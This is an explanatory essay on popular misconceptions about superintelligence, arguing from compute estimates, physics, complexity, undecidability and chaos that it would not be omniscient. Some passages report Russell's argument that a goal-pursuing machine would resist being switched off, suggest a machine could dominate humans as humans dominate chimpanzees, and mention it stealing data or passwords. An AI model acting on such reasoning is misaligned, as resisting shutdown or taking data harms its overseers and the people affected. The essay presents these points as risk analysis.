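# Popular misconceptions about superintelligence and their effect on public expectations of AI risk

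## What superintelligence means and what people imagine it would know

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human thinking in nearly every field. Nobody has built such a system, and researchers disagree about whether and when anyone will. The idea entered the scientific literature in the 1960s. A popular image has since developed of a machine that analyses everything there is to know within seconds and acts on the result before anyone can respond. *Instant omniscience* is a short name for the belief that a superintelligence would know or work out everything within moments of being switched on.

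*The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a two-part essay on the blog *Wait But Why*, gave a vivid picture of superintelligence. Kottke (2015) shared its central passage on his own blog, in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, as something that could happen. In the passage, a computer takes decades to reach the understanding of a four-year-old child. Within an hour of reaching that level, it produces the theory that unifies general relativity and quantum mechanics, which no physicist has managed. Ninety minutes after that, it is "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". According to the passage, people have no word for an IQ of 12,952.

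People still imagine superintelligence as all-knowing and all-powerful. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) describes the common fear, and for some people the hope, that AI would build its own successors "until finally it understood everything and could control everything". This idea can also preoccupy people who think it improbable. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) recalled that he would have put the probability of an all-powerful machine suddenly arriving at well under 50%, but that "it dominated my thinking".

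### Bostrom's definition and the three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to fix the meaning of the word. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. What the intellect is made of did not matter to him, nor whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform far worse than one person: nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he shortened the definition to an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". (The US government's use of "Super Intelligence" in 2026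 as a name for all AI has little to do with either wording.)

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes in his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation, and it is best at work that can be split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot.

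The three forms differ in what they could do quickly. In an example from the same notes, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. A speed superintelligence would also find the outside world very slow. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one, a month-long experiment would seem to last 83 years. Bostrom's view was that each form could eventually build the other two, so all three have the same "indirect reach" even though they start out good at different things. The idea of instant omniscience treats the three forms as one and leaves out the time each would need to build the others.

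Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Definitions vary, but the term usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work at human level. Google DeepMind defined it in 2025 as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A system could meet that standard and still be no better than a competent professional at anything.

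### Far better than humans, or all-knowing

The belief in a mind that knows everything is much older than computers. In an 1814 essay on probability, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and was vast enough to analyse that information. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for it, and that it would see the future as plainly as the past. Laplace was describing an ideal rather than forecasting a machine, and he added that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from it, however far science advanced.

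Laplace imagined an intelligence with the complete laws of nature, complete data and the capacity to calculate. Bostrom defines superintelligence only by ability relative to humans, without specifying what information it would have. A machine could greatly outperform people without knowing everything about the world. For example, if the best physicians correctly diagnosed a rare disease in five cases out of ten, a machine that did so in nine would greatly exceed human performance but still be wrong about one patient in ten.

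In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) defined the gap between superintelligence and omniscience more precisely by asking how much room there is to outperform humans at a given task. There can be little room because the task is easy, as with noughts and crosses, which people already play almost perfectly, or because it is so hard that no intelligence could do it well. Their standard example of a task that hard is forecasting day-by-day weather more than about ten days ahead, since tiny measurement errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. They found such limits even for a superintelligence with arbitrarily high cognitive ability and unlimited computing power within the laws of physics, which is far more than Bostrom's definition requires. They also accepted that many tasks leave ample room to outperform humans, so the limits rule out omniscience but not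 superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

### Whether intelligence is a single scale

Saying that a machine is 170,000 times more intelligent than a person requires a unit of intelligence. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) denied that there is one. Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, compared the usual picture, a line running from small animals up through geniuses to machines, with the discredited "ladder" of evolution. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Because intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own range, Kelly called "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept". He also argued that every engineering design involves trade-offs, and that after two centuries of industry no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task, although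 machines as a class do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, gave the objection a more careful form. The two philosophers treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. To turn this into one number, someone would have to list the kinds of task, score a system on each and combine the scores. In the simplest case the result is a weighted sum,

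S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where each *a* is a score and each *w* says how much that task counts. Nothing in nature fixes the weights, or even the list of tasks. A system might come out at 3.56 on one scheme and at a very different value on another that is just as reasonable. This also affects talk of intelligence growing exponentially, because a curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis.

They call what AI has instead "strange intelligence": superhuman ability in some areas, subhuman performance in others, and surprising errors even in areas of strength. A single success or failure therefore proves little about a system's general intelligence. A high score on an IQ test does not show that a system is broadly capable. A program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but this does not show that it lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions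 does not show that people lack it.

The systems of late 2026 fit that description. OpenAI has announced that its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Three years earlier, it had rated its models as good at grade-school mathematics. Anthropic says that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge. Both are the companies' own claims, and both concern fields where, as The Korea Times points out, feedback is fast and answers are clearly right or wrong. AI has been weaker where results are slow or messy, as in the search for cancer cures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that AI systems still struggle to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably, and that people keep revising the tests of intelligence as machines pass them.

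Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, responded to Kelly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He agreed that intelligence has many dimensions and that it is meaningless to compare a Go program with a search engine. But a machine could exceed humans on every relevant dimension, and then it would be smarter by Kelly's own standard. In the sum above, if every *a* is higher for the machine than for the human, the machine has the higher total under any choice of positive weights. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" describes something close to this. The many-dimensions objection is therefore a good argument against the figure of 170,000, but not against Bostrom's definition.

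Russell then argued that the machine would not need to surpass humans at everything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, including for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. This strong example shows that superiority in the abilities that decide conflicts can be enough for dominance, with or without superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. That is a different conclusion from the one about all dimensions. The example also suggests that a machine would not need instant omniscience to be dangerous, since humans gained their power over chimpanzees without being able to predict what any particular chimpanzee would do.

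The remaining part of the objection is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction that people will keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from brains. They therefore expect that very powerful but uneven systems are much likelier than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything. They may well be right, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns that people who expect AI to become humanlike before it becomes formidable may be caught off guard. Kelly's trade-off argument also looks weaker than it did in 2017. He expected a general-purpose mind to do many things passably and none of them very well, but Schneider observes that general chatbots already surpass people in a variety of ways while failing at tasks as basic as counting.

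### Being mistaken about something that does not exist

Nobody has built a superintelligence, but beliefs about it can still be wrong, just as it would be wrong to think that a bridge across the Atlantic would weigh nothing. It helps to sort these mistaken beliefs by what they conflict with.

Some beliefs about superintelligence contradict physics, mathematics or logic. One example is the belief that it could forecast the weather on a particular afternoon years ahead. Heninger and Johnson explain that such a forecast would need perfectly precise measurements, which Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out however advanced AI becomes.

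Other misconceptions come from misunderstanding the argument for AI risk. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has played down the danger by arguing that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. But Russell's argument depends on goals, not emotions. A machine pursuing almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then fail to achieve that objective. Pointing out that machines lack a survival instinct doesn't answer this argument, though a critic can reject it on other grounds, such as doubting that real systems will pursue fixed objectives so consistently.

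Beliefs of both kinds are misconceptions because they rest on errors of physics or of reading. A third group consists of forecasts on which informed people differ. Someone who holds one may turn out to be wrong without having made an error of that kind. The main example is the intelligence explosion. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine surpassing people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so runaway improvement would "unquestionably" follow. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on such an event, but he doubts that the question deserves this central place. He also published a guest essay by Ramez Naam arguing that no explosion is imminent.

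Misconceptions can make superintelligence look harmless as well as all-powerful. Russell's list of bad arguments includes the claim that no physical quantity can be infinite, so intelligence must be finite and the worry is overblown. The premise may be true, but a limit far above human ability would still leave plenty of room for danger. Kelly relied on a similar premise when he described an infinite scale of intelligence as the core belief behind superintelligence. Bostrom's definition, however, does not require infinite intelligence, and he wrote in 1998 that physical limits on storing and processing information must eventually end the exponential growth of computing power.

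### The steps that instant omniscience assumes

The idea that a superintelligence would instantly know everything is true only if six separate assumptions are all true, although it seems to be a single belief. The example of a machine that finishes physics within an hour shows what each assumption involves.

1. Having the data. The facts that decide between rival theories must already exist in a form the machine can read. If they depend on an experiment that nobody has run, they do not.
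2. Processing the data. The machine must be able to read and compute all of it in the time allowed.
3. Inferring. The data must single out the right explanation. Several theories can fit the same observations equally well, and more thought about those observations alone will not choose between them.
4. Predicting. Knowing the laws must be enough to say what will happen. The weather shows that it sometimes is not, even when the equations are well understood.
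5. Acting. The machine must be able to turn its conclusions into results in the world without waiting for equipment, materials or other people.
6. Having become that capable at once. A system with the understanding of a four-year-old must turn into one that can do all of this in an afternoon. Bostrom, in his contribution to Edge's *WHAT WILL CHANGE EVERYTHING?* (2009), described one type of scenario in which a machine redesigns itself in ever faster cycles and reaches radical superintelligence within "weeks, hours". In the same text he allowed that the transition might instead be gradual, with several systems advancing side by side.

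## How long it would take to read and compute everything

Electronic parts work far faster than nerve cells, and the belief that a machine could analyse everything in seconds starts from this fact. Bostrom compared their speeds in a passage of his 2014 book; the passage is available online as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million metres a second. Because neurons are so slow, a brain can't do much more than a hundred steps in a row in under a second, but it makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at once.

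### Clock speed and thinking speed

The forum essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why a chip's clock speed does not mean that an AI thinks ten million times faster than a person. One cycle of an AI chip's clock lasts about a nanosecond, but every useful step in a language model's work takes longer. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 cycles. The model's basic operation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and doing one such multiplication efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model does about 200 of them in sequence to produce one token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. That takes 20 milliseconds, or more than 20 million clock cycles, so the model produces 50 tokens a second.

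At that rate, a model writes about 20 to 40 times faster than a quick typist. Computers multiply large whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. How much faster a machine is than a person therefore depends on the task.

Language models can run faster than fifty tokens a second. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that the company's Gemini 3.5 Flash produces text four times faster than other leading models, and a specially optimised version twelve times faster. An engineer who commented on the forum essay argued that building a separate circuit for every connection in a model could make it run about a million times faster than a brain, though it would take thousands of times more hardware. The essayist called this speculative and pointed out that signals would need time to cross so much silicon. Both agreed that the speed of today's models is partly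 a choice about cost and quality. Machines could plausibly think much faster than people, but a chip's clock rate doesn't show how much faster.

### A worked example

The claim about reading everything is easier to test because researchers have estimated each number involved. "Reading" here means passing a text through a language model once.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public text written by humans at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This "effective" stock includes only text good enough for training a model and allows for using the same text several times. The paper's estimate of the raw amount starts from about 250 billion pages in Google's index, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives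 a median of 510 trillion tokens. The estimate for the whole web, including pages that search engines do not list, is 3,100 trillion.

The work per token depends on the size of the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, count one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Parameters are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. A model with 100 billion active parameters thus needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The chip in this example is Nvidia's H100, which can do 989 trillion operations a second according to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. That is close to 10¹⁵. For a cluster of 200,000 such chips, the calculation is:

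3 × 10¹⁴ tokens × 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

6 × 10²⁵ operations ÷ (200,000 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) = 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days

A token is about 0.8 English words, so the stock comes to 240 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 1.8 million years to read it all.

Larger collections of chips finish sooner. Epoch AI, the research organisation that also estimated the text stock, estimates that OpenAI has computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. The world total exceeded 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

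| Reader | Time for 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| One person, without a break | 1.8 million years |
| One H100 | 1,900 years |
| 200,000 H100s | 3.5 days |
| OpenAI's chips | 10 hours |
| All AI chips in the world | about 1 hour |

The machine times assume that every chip runs at its full rated speed, which rarely happens. At half speed, the cluster takes a week. A single chip reads about a thousand times faster than a person, and the rest of the advantage comes from 200,000 chips working on different pages at once.

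Finishing in one second would take 60 billion H100s, about 4,000 times the world total in January 2026. "Seconds" is therefore wrong for any existing hardware, but nothing in physics rules it out. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Nine years at that rate would be enough, but spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and growth may well slow.

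Google's models processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to both Pichai and Fortune (2026), which equals the entire effective stock of public text about every three days. The comparison is loose because Google's count covers everything its models process, and much of that is not new text. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objected, about an earlier and smaller total, that such figures mostly reflect computing effort rather than practical value. Still, Google already processes text on the scale of the worked example, and this has not made its models omniscient.

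### Reading is not the same as connecting

A model must be trained on a text to learn it, because processing the text once does not change the model. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's count, training takes three times as many operations as processing alone, so the cluster would need more than ten days.

Connecting everything with everything else would take far more computation. Language models relate the words of a text to one another through attention, which compares each token with the tokens before it. This adds little work for texts of ordinary length, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave it out of their model. But attention's work per token grows in proportion to the length of the text. For a language model with 100 layers that represents each token by 10,000 numbers, processing all 300 trillion tokens as a single text would make the total work per token roughly three billion times larger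 and would take the cluster nearly 30 million years.

Nobody would build a system that way. Search engines, summaries and training let a model connect distant facts with a tiny fraction of the computation, because they skip almost all of the possible comparisons. A machine that used these methods could find many connections that people have missed, but it would not have examined every connection.

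How much a system has read is a poor measure of how much it understands, because people can understand a lot after taking in relatively few words. The blog Educating Silicon (2024) estimates that a person has taken in about 150 million words by the age of 20, less than a millionth of the stock in the worked example.

### Video, sensors and missing data

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that online video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens and online images to 300 trillion. If the cluster also had to process these and all the text on the web, it would need about 55 days. This figure relies on a crude conversion of 30 tokens for each image or second of video, which is enough to describe a scene roughly but not to record every face and number plate in it.

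Reading everything would take much longer if "everything" included all digital data. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that the world creates, captures or copies 33 billion terabytes of data a year. The text of the indexed web is about 2,000 terabytes. At four bytes per token, the 200,000 chips would need around 260,000 years to process one year's data, and all the AI chips in the world would need about 3,500 years. These times are upper bounds, because much of the data consists of copies and of video that a system could compress or ignore. But the system would have to choose what to ignore before examining it closely, and it could choose wrongly.

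Faster chips also don't give a machine access to data that is private or was never recorded. Educating Silicon estimates that companies and individuals hold about 20 trillion tokens of private computer code, compared with 0.78 trillion tokens of public code. Private messages are spread across competing platforms, and the law restricts how they can be used. A machine might buy some of this data, persuade people to share it, or steal it, but each of these takes time. Other information was never recorded, such as what two people said on a walk or the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

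### Physical limits

Signals cannot travel faster than light. Ho and colleagues point out that light covers only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100. A message to the other side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds, so a mind spread over the planet could not react as a whole in less time. Signal delay restricts the size of machines much less than the size of brains. In Bostrom's example, a brain can be no larger than about a tenth of a cubic metre if its most distant parts are to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, while an electronic system with the same delay could be as large as a dwarf planet.

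Delay matters most where each step depends on the one before. Separate pages can easily be divided among chips for reading. Training is harder to divide because the model must finish one batch of text before starting the next and must work through its layers in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the limits on a three-month training run with current technology. Above about 10²⁸ operations, chips spend more and more of their time waiting for data, and above about 10³¹ the run becomes infeasible however many chips are used. That upper limit is more than 100,000 times the work in the reading example. Better connections between chips might raise it a hundredfold, but going further would require different training methods.

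Energy is another limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's hardware uses far more. *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission* (Whitelam, 2026) gives figures of 10,000 to a million times kT for a simple logic operation and more than 100 million times kT for the kind of arithmetic that AI chips do.

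Conventional chips will probably stop improving well before they reach Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that the chips' energy efficiency can rise about 200-fold, though the true figure could easily be five times higher or lower. After a 200-fold gain, chips running on the cluster's present power supply could read all the text in about 25 minutes. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports an experiment in which erasing ordinary computer memory cells took more energy than Landauer's limit, even when the researchers erased them extremely slowly.

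But Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to computing itself. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the only way around it is reversible computing, in which the inputs of each step can be reconstructed from its outputs. Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that every computation can be done this way. A real machine would still need energy to correct its errors.

The most general limit on computing speed comes from quantum mechanics. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* showed that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as energy (E = mc²), the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Such a computer would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and removing its errors would take about as much power as the Sun emits. Lloyd's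 estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter is about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. An H100 falls short of this lower figure by a factor of roughly 10²⁰, even allowing for the many elementary steps in each of its arithmetic operations.

These limits are real but remote. They matter for omniscience because some problems outgrow even a computer at Lloyd's limit.

### Combinatorial explosion

Suppose a planner has to make n yes-or-no choices, such as which classes go into which slots of a timetable, while meeting a long list of conditions. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations, so each additional choice doubles the number. This growth is called combinatorial explosion. If the cluster from the reading example could check one combination per operation, it would check every combination of 60 choices in a hundredth of a second. It would need 200 years for 100 choices and 200 million years for 120.

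Faster hardware helps little. A machine that is k times faster can handle log₂ k more choices in the same time. A cluster a million times faster could therefore handle about 20 more, or 120 choices instead of 100 in 200 years. If the number of steps grew only as the square of the number of choices, the same speed-up would allow a thousand times as many choices. One kilogram of matter computing at Lloyd's limit since the Big Bang would have handled about 227 choices. *Computational capacity of the universe* extends the limit to all the matter there is, which raises the number only to about 400.

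Better methods can achieve more than better hardware. When each condition involves no more than three of the choices, mathematicians know procedures that need roughly 1.31ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ. With one of these, 200 years of computing would be enough for more than 250 choices instead of 100. A superintelligence would presumably be good at finding such shortcuts. P versus NP is the open question of whether any shortcut can remove the explosion in steps altogether. Most experts believe that none can, but nobody has proved it. For some other problems, such as perfect play in a version of chess on boards of any size, mathematicians have proved that no fast method exists, so a superintelligence could not find one either.

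### Undecidable problems

Some problems can't be solved by any general method, fast or slow. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H's output is yes, D runs for ever, and if it is no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs for ever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run for ever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

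This argument doesn't depend on speed, memory or intelligence, so it applies to any superintelligence that runs on a computer. It also rules out a general method for answering many more practical-sounding questions, such as whether a program will ever delete a certain file. A perfect answer to the halting problem would also settle famous questions in mathematics, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A program that searches for a counterexample and stops when it finds one will run for ever if and only if the conjecture is true.

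Turing's result only rules out a method that works for all programs. People prove every day that particular programs will stop, and a superintelligence might do so for nearly every program that anyone cares about, and might even prove Goldbach's conjecture.

### When a good approximate answer is enough

For many practical problems, a machine does not need the perfect answer. There are far too many possible routes through thousands of cities to check them all, yet ordinary software finds routes within a few per cent of the shortest. Nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs on ordinary computers have since become far stronger than any human player. To win, a program only has to play better than its opponent. People who argue that AI must be harmless because some problems are intractable overlook that imperfect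 answers are often good enough.

The reply does not work for every problem. For some, finding a reasonably good answer is about as hard as finding the best one. One example is finding the largest group of people in a big network who all know one another. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee finding such a group of anywhere near the maximum size. For other problems, an almost correct answer has no value. A mathematical proof with one false step is invalid, and a safety check that covers most of a program's possible behaviour can miss the part that causes an accident. Long-range weather forecasts are a separate case because they lack exact data rather than computing time.

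Encryption relies on this all-or-nothing quality. If a key has 128 binary digits, a guess with 127 of them correct still fails. The key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and the cluster would need more than 50 billion years to try them all. Greater speed will not break the cipher unless it has a flaw that someone can discover. Intruders usually avoid the problem by stealing a password or exploiting a mistake in the surrounding software, and a capable machine could do the same.

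## What can be inferred and predicted from limited data

A machine that has read everything available may still have very little evidence about a particular question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message* that a superintelligence could learn far more from so little evidence than people expect. Arthur Frost has adapted the story for an animated video.

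### "That Alien Message"

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times more common than on ours. One night, stars all over the galaxy begin to change brightness, one star per second as seen from Earth. Over a month and a half the changes add up to about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Scientists study them for ten years, and one of their two leading theories is that the bits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives and supports that theory. More follow at long intervals, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the scientists expected. Humanity turns out to be living in a simulation run by rather slow-witted aliens. People study the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' internet and start building machines in the aliens' world. This takes three days for the aliens and half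 a billion years for humanity.

Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple", though it might still rank Newton's mechanics higher. It might even guess general relativity from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. A later summary for forum readers made the smaller claim that a huge team of experts could deduce from one or two frames "principles on the order of Galilean gravity", roughly that things fall with constant acceleration.

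Yudkowsky accepted that finite data can support only so many conclusions, but he thought the limit was very far off. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Ten bits can therefore narrow about a thousand equally likely hypotheses down to one, and n bits can do the same for 2ⁿ hypotheses. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds about seven million bits, and the basic equations of physics fit on a page or two, so by this count three frames hold more than enough data to identify those equations.

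The ideal learner in this argument uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could represent, gives more weight to simpler ones and updates the weights with each observation. This would require infinite computing power. Yudkowsky said he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would not come close to using its data as efficiently.

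### Why many theories fit the same few frames

In a 2023 reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued mainly that the frames contain plenty of bits but very few about gravity. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, a machine could infer that it was a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third frame would show that objects can speed up. After that, each new frame would mostly repeat what the earlier ones had shown. Similarly, a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on is hardly more informative than one from a toy camera.

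A small calculation shows how little three frames settle. Suppose they give the apple's height at times 0, 1 and 2. A curve with constant acceleration can pass through any three heights, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the acceleration really is constant. For any number c, adding the term

c · t(t − 1)(t − 2)

produces another curve through the same three points, because the term is zero at all three times. A fourth frame would determine c, but more complicated curves would still fit. A preference for simple theories favours c = 0, which in this case is correct.

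Even thousands of frames would not reveal why the apple accelerates. The camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple. A video of two apples would seem to count against this explanation, because they fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. They do attract each other, but for 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is about ten billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. A preference for simple theories would therefore lead the machine away from the correct explanation.

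Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why more thought cannot settle a tie between theories that predict the same data. For two theories A and B,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)].

The left side is the ratio of the two theories' probabilities after the observation, and the first factor on the right is that ratio before it. The second factor is the ratio of the probabilities each theory gave to the data. If both theories predicted the data equally well, this factor is 1 and the observation doesn't change their relative probabilities.

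Experiments can distinguish between the theories by creating conditions in which they predict different results. In the 1790s Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls, one weighing about 160 kilograms, using a delicate balance that he shielded from air currents. Testing general relativity required even finer measurements. Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and astronomers had to photograph a solar eclipse to see the Sun bend starlight by less than a thousandth of a degree. A webcam pointed at an apple records none of these effects. titotal also revealed that the apple and grass in his illustrations were computer graphics, made without using either theory of gravity.

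titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that the frames would make Newton's theory highly probable and general relativity fairly likely. That claim is wrong, but Yudkowsky's wording is weaker. A machine that had explored enough mathematics could well have Einstein's equations on its list of candidates, and they are short for anyone who already understands the geometry of curved space. On this reading the claim may be true, but the apple contributes almost nothing to it. The machine would have thought of general relativity without knowing whether it was correct.

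A real AI would have much more to work with, as titotal acknowledged. He expected that it could discover the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same experimental results. Today's models learn from texts that report those results. Background knowledge can make a small observation very informative. For example, astronomers can tell what a distant star is made of from its light because chemists have recorded the light of the same elements in laboratories. A superintelligence could probably find many such connections that people have missed. It would still lack the answer to a question if nobody had made the observation needed to settle it. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) gives the example of a new drug, whose effect on a whole human body researchers often can't deduce from its chemistry.

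### How chaos limits prediction

Heninger and Johnson describe how errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems, a problem even for a machine that knew the laws of nature. These errors can come from imperfect measurements, but also from rounding in computers, disturbances from a system's surroundings, and the random motion of atoms.

An investigation for the research group AI Impacts used pinball as an example. A ball bounces between three round bumpers, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, that stand 5 centimetres apart. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its expected path, the curved surface sends it off at a slightly different angle, and the gap between the expected and actual paths widens until the next bumper. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the size of an atom grows to more than 2 centimetres after 12 bounces, so nobody can predict whether the ball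 will hit the next bumper.

The general formula for how far ahead a forecast can reach is

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Here t is the prediction horizon, the time until the forecast becomes useless. The initial error is δ₀, and Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. The Lyapunov exponent, λ (lambda), is the rate at which errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm. Setting the growing error, δ₀e^(λt), equal to Δ and solving for t gives the formula.

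If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely makes δ₀ a thousand times smaller and extends the horizon by ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. A millionfold improvement adds about 40 days. Each equal gain in time requires multiplying the precision by the same factor, a pattern Heninger and Johnson call "logarithmic returns".

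Better measurements may extend forecasts even less in the atmosphere, because errors grow faster in small eddies than in large weather systems. Each improvement has to capture smaller eddies, which stay predictable for less time. If the first improvement added five days to the forecast and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed ten days. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that weather seems to have a fixed horizon of this kind, however small the initial uncertainty. The 20-day gain in the earlier example is therefore optimistic for real weather.

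Even very weak outside influences can make a system unpredictable. *The Structure of Opacity* recounts the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make the paths of molecules in a box of gas unpredictable after about fifty collisions. A superintelligence could not correct for the effect of every such electron.

### What stays predictable

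Some properties of a chaotic system can still be predicted. The pressure of a gas is easy to calculate, even though nobody can say which molecule will strike a particular spot on its container. Likewise, a forecaster can use past records to estimate the chance of rain in Paris on a given day next July without being able to say whether it will rain. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence could be better than people at predicting such statistics and might find patterns that people have overlooked. Some chaotic systems are harder to predict because their averages also change unpredictably. In others, a small difference at the start can lead to a completely different pattern of behaviour.

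How much chaos limits prediction also depends on how quickly errors grow. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) estimates that errors in predicting the slow flow of rock inside the Earth would take at least 100,000 years to grow substantially, if the flow is chaotic at all. Chaos in that flow would therefore not prevent predictions on a human timescale.

### Brains and manipulation

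Heninger and Johnson also asked whether chaos makes people unpredictable. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects the evidence, which is strongest for single nerve cells and small networks. In one set of experiments, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and humans. When the flashes were slow, the nerve cells responded to each one in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second, the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 it repeated only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic.

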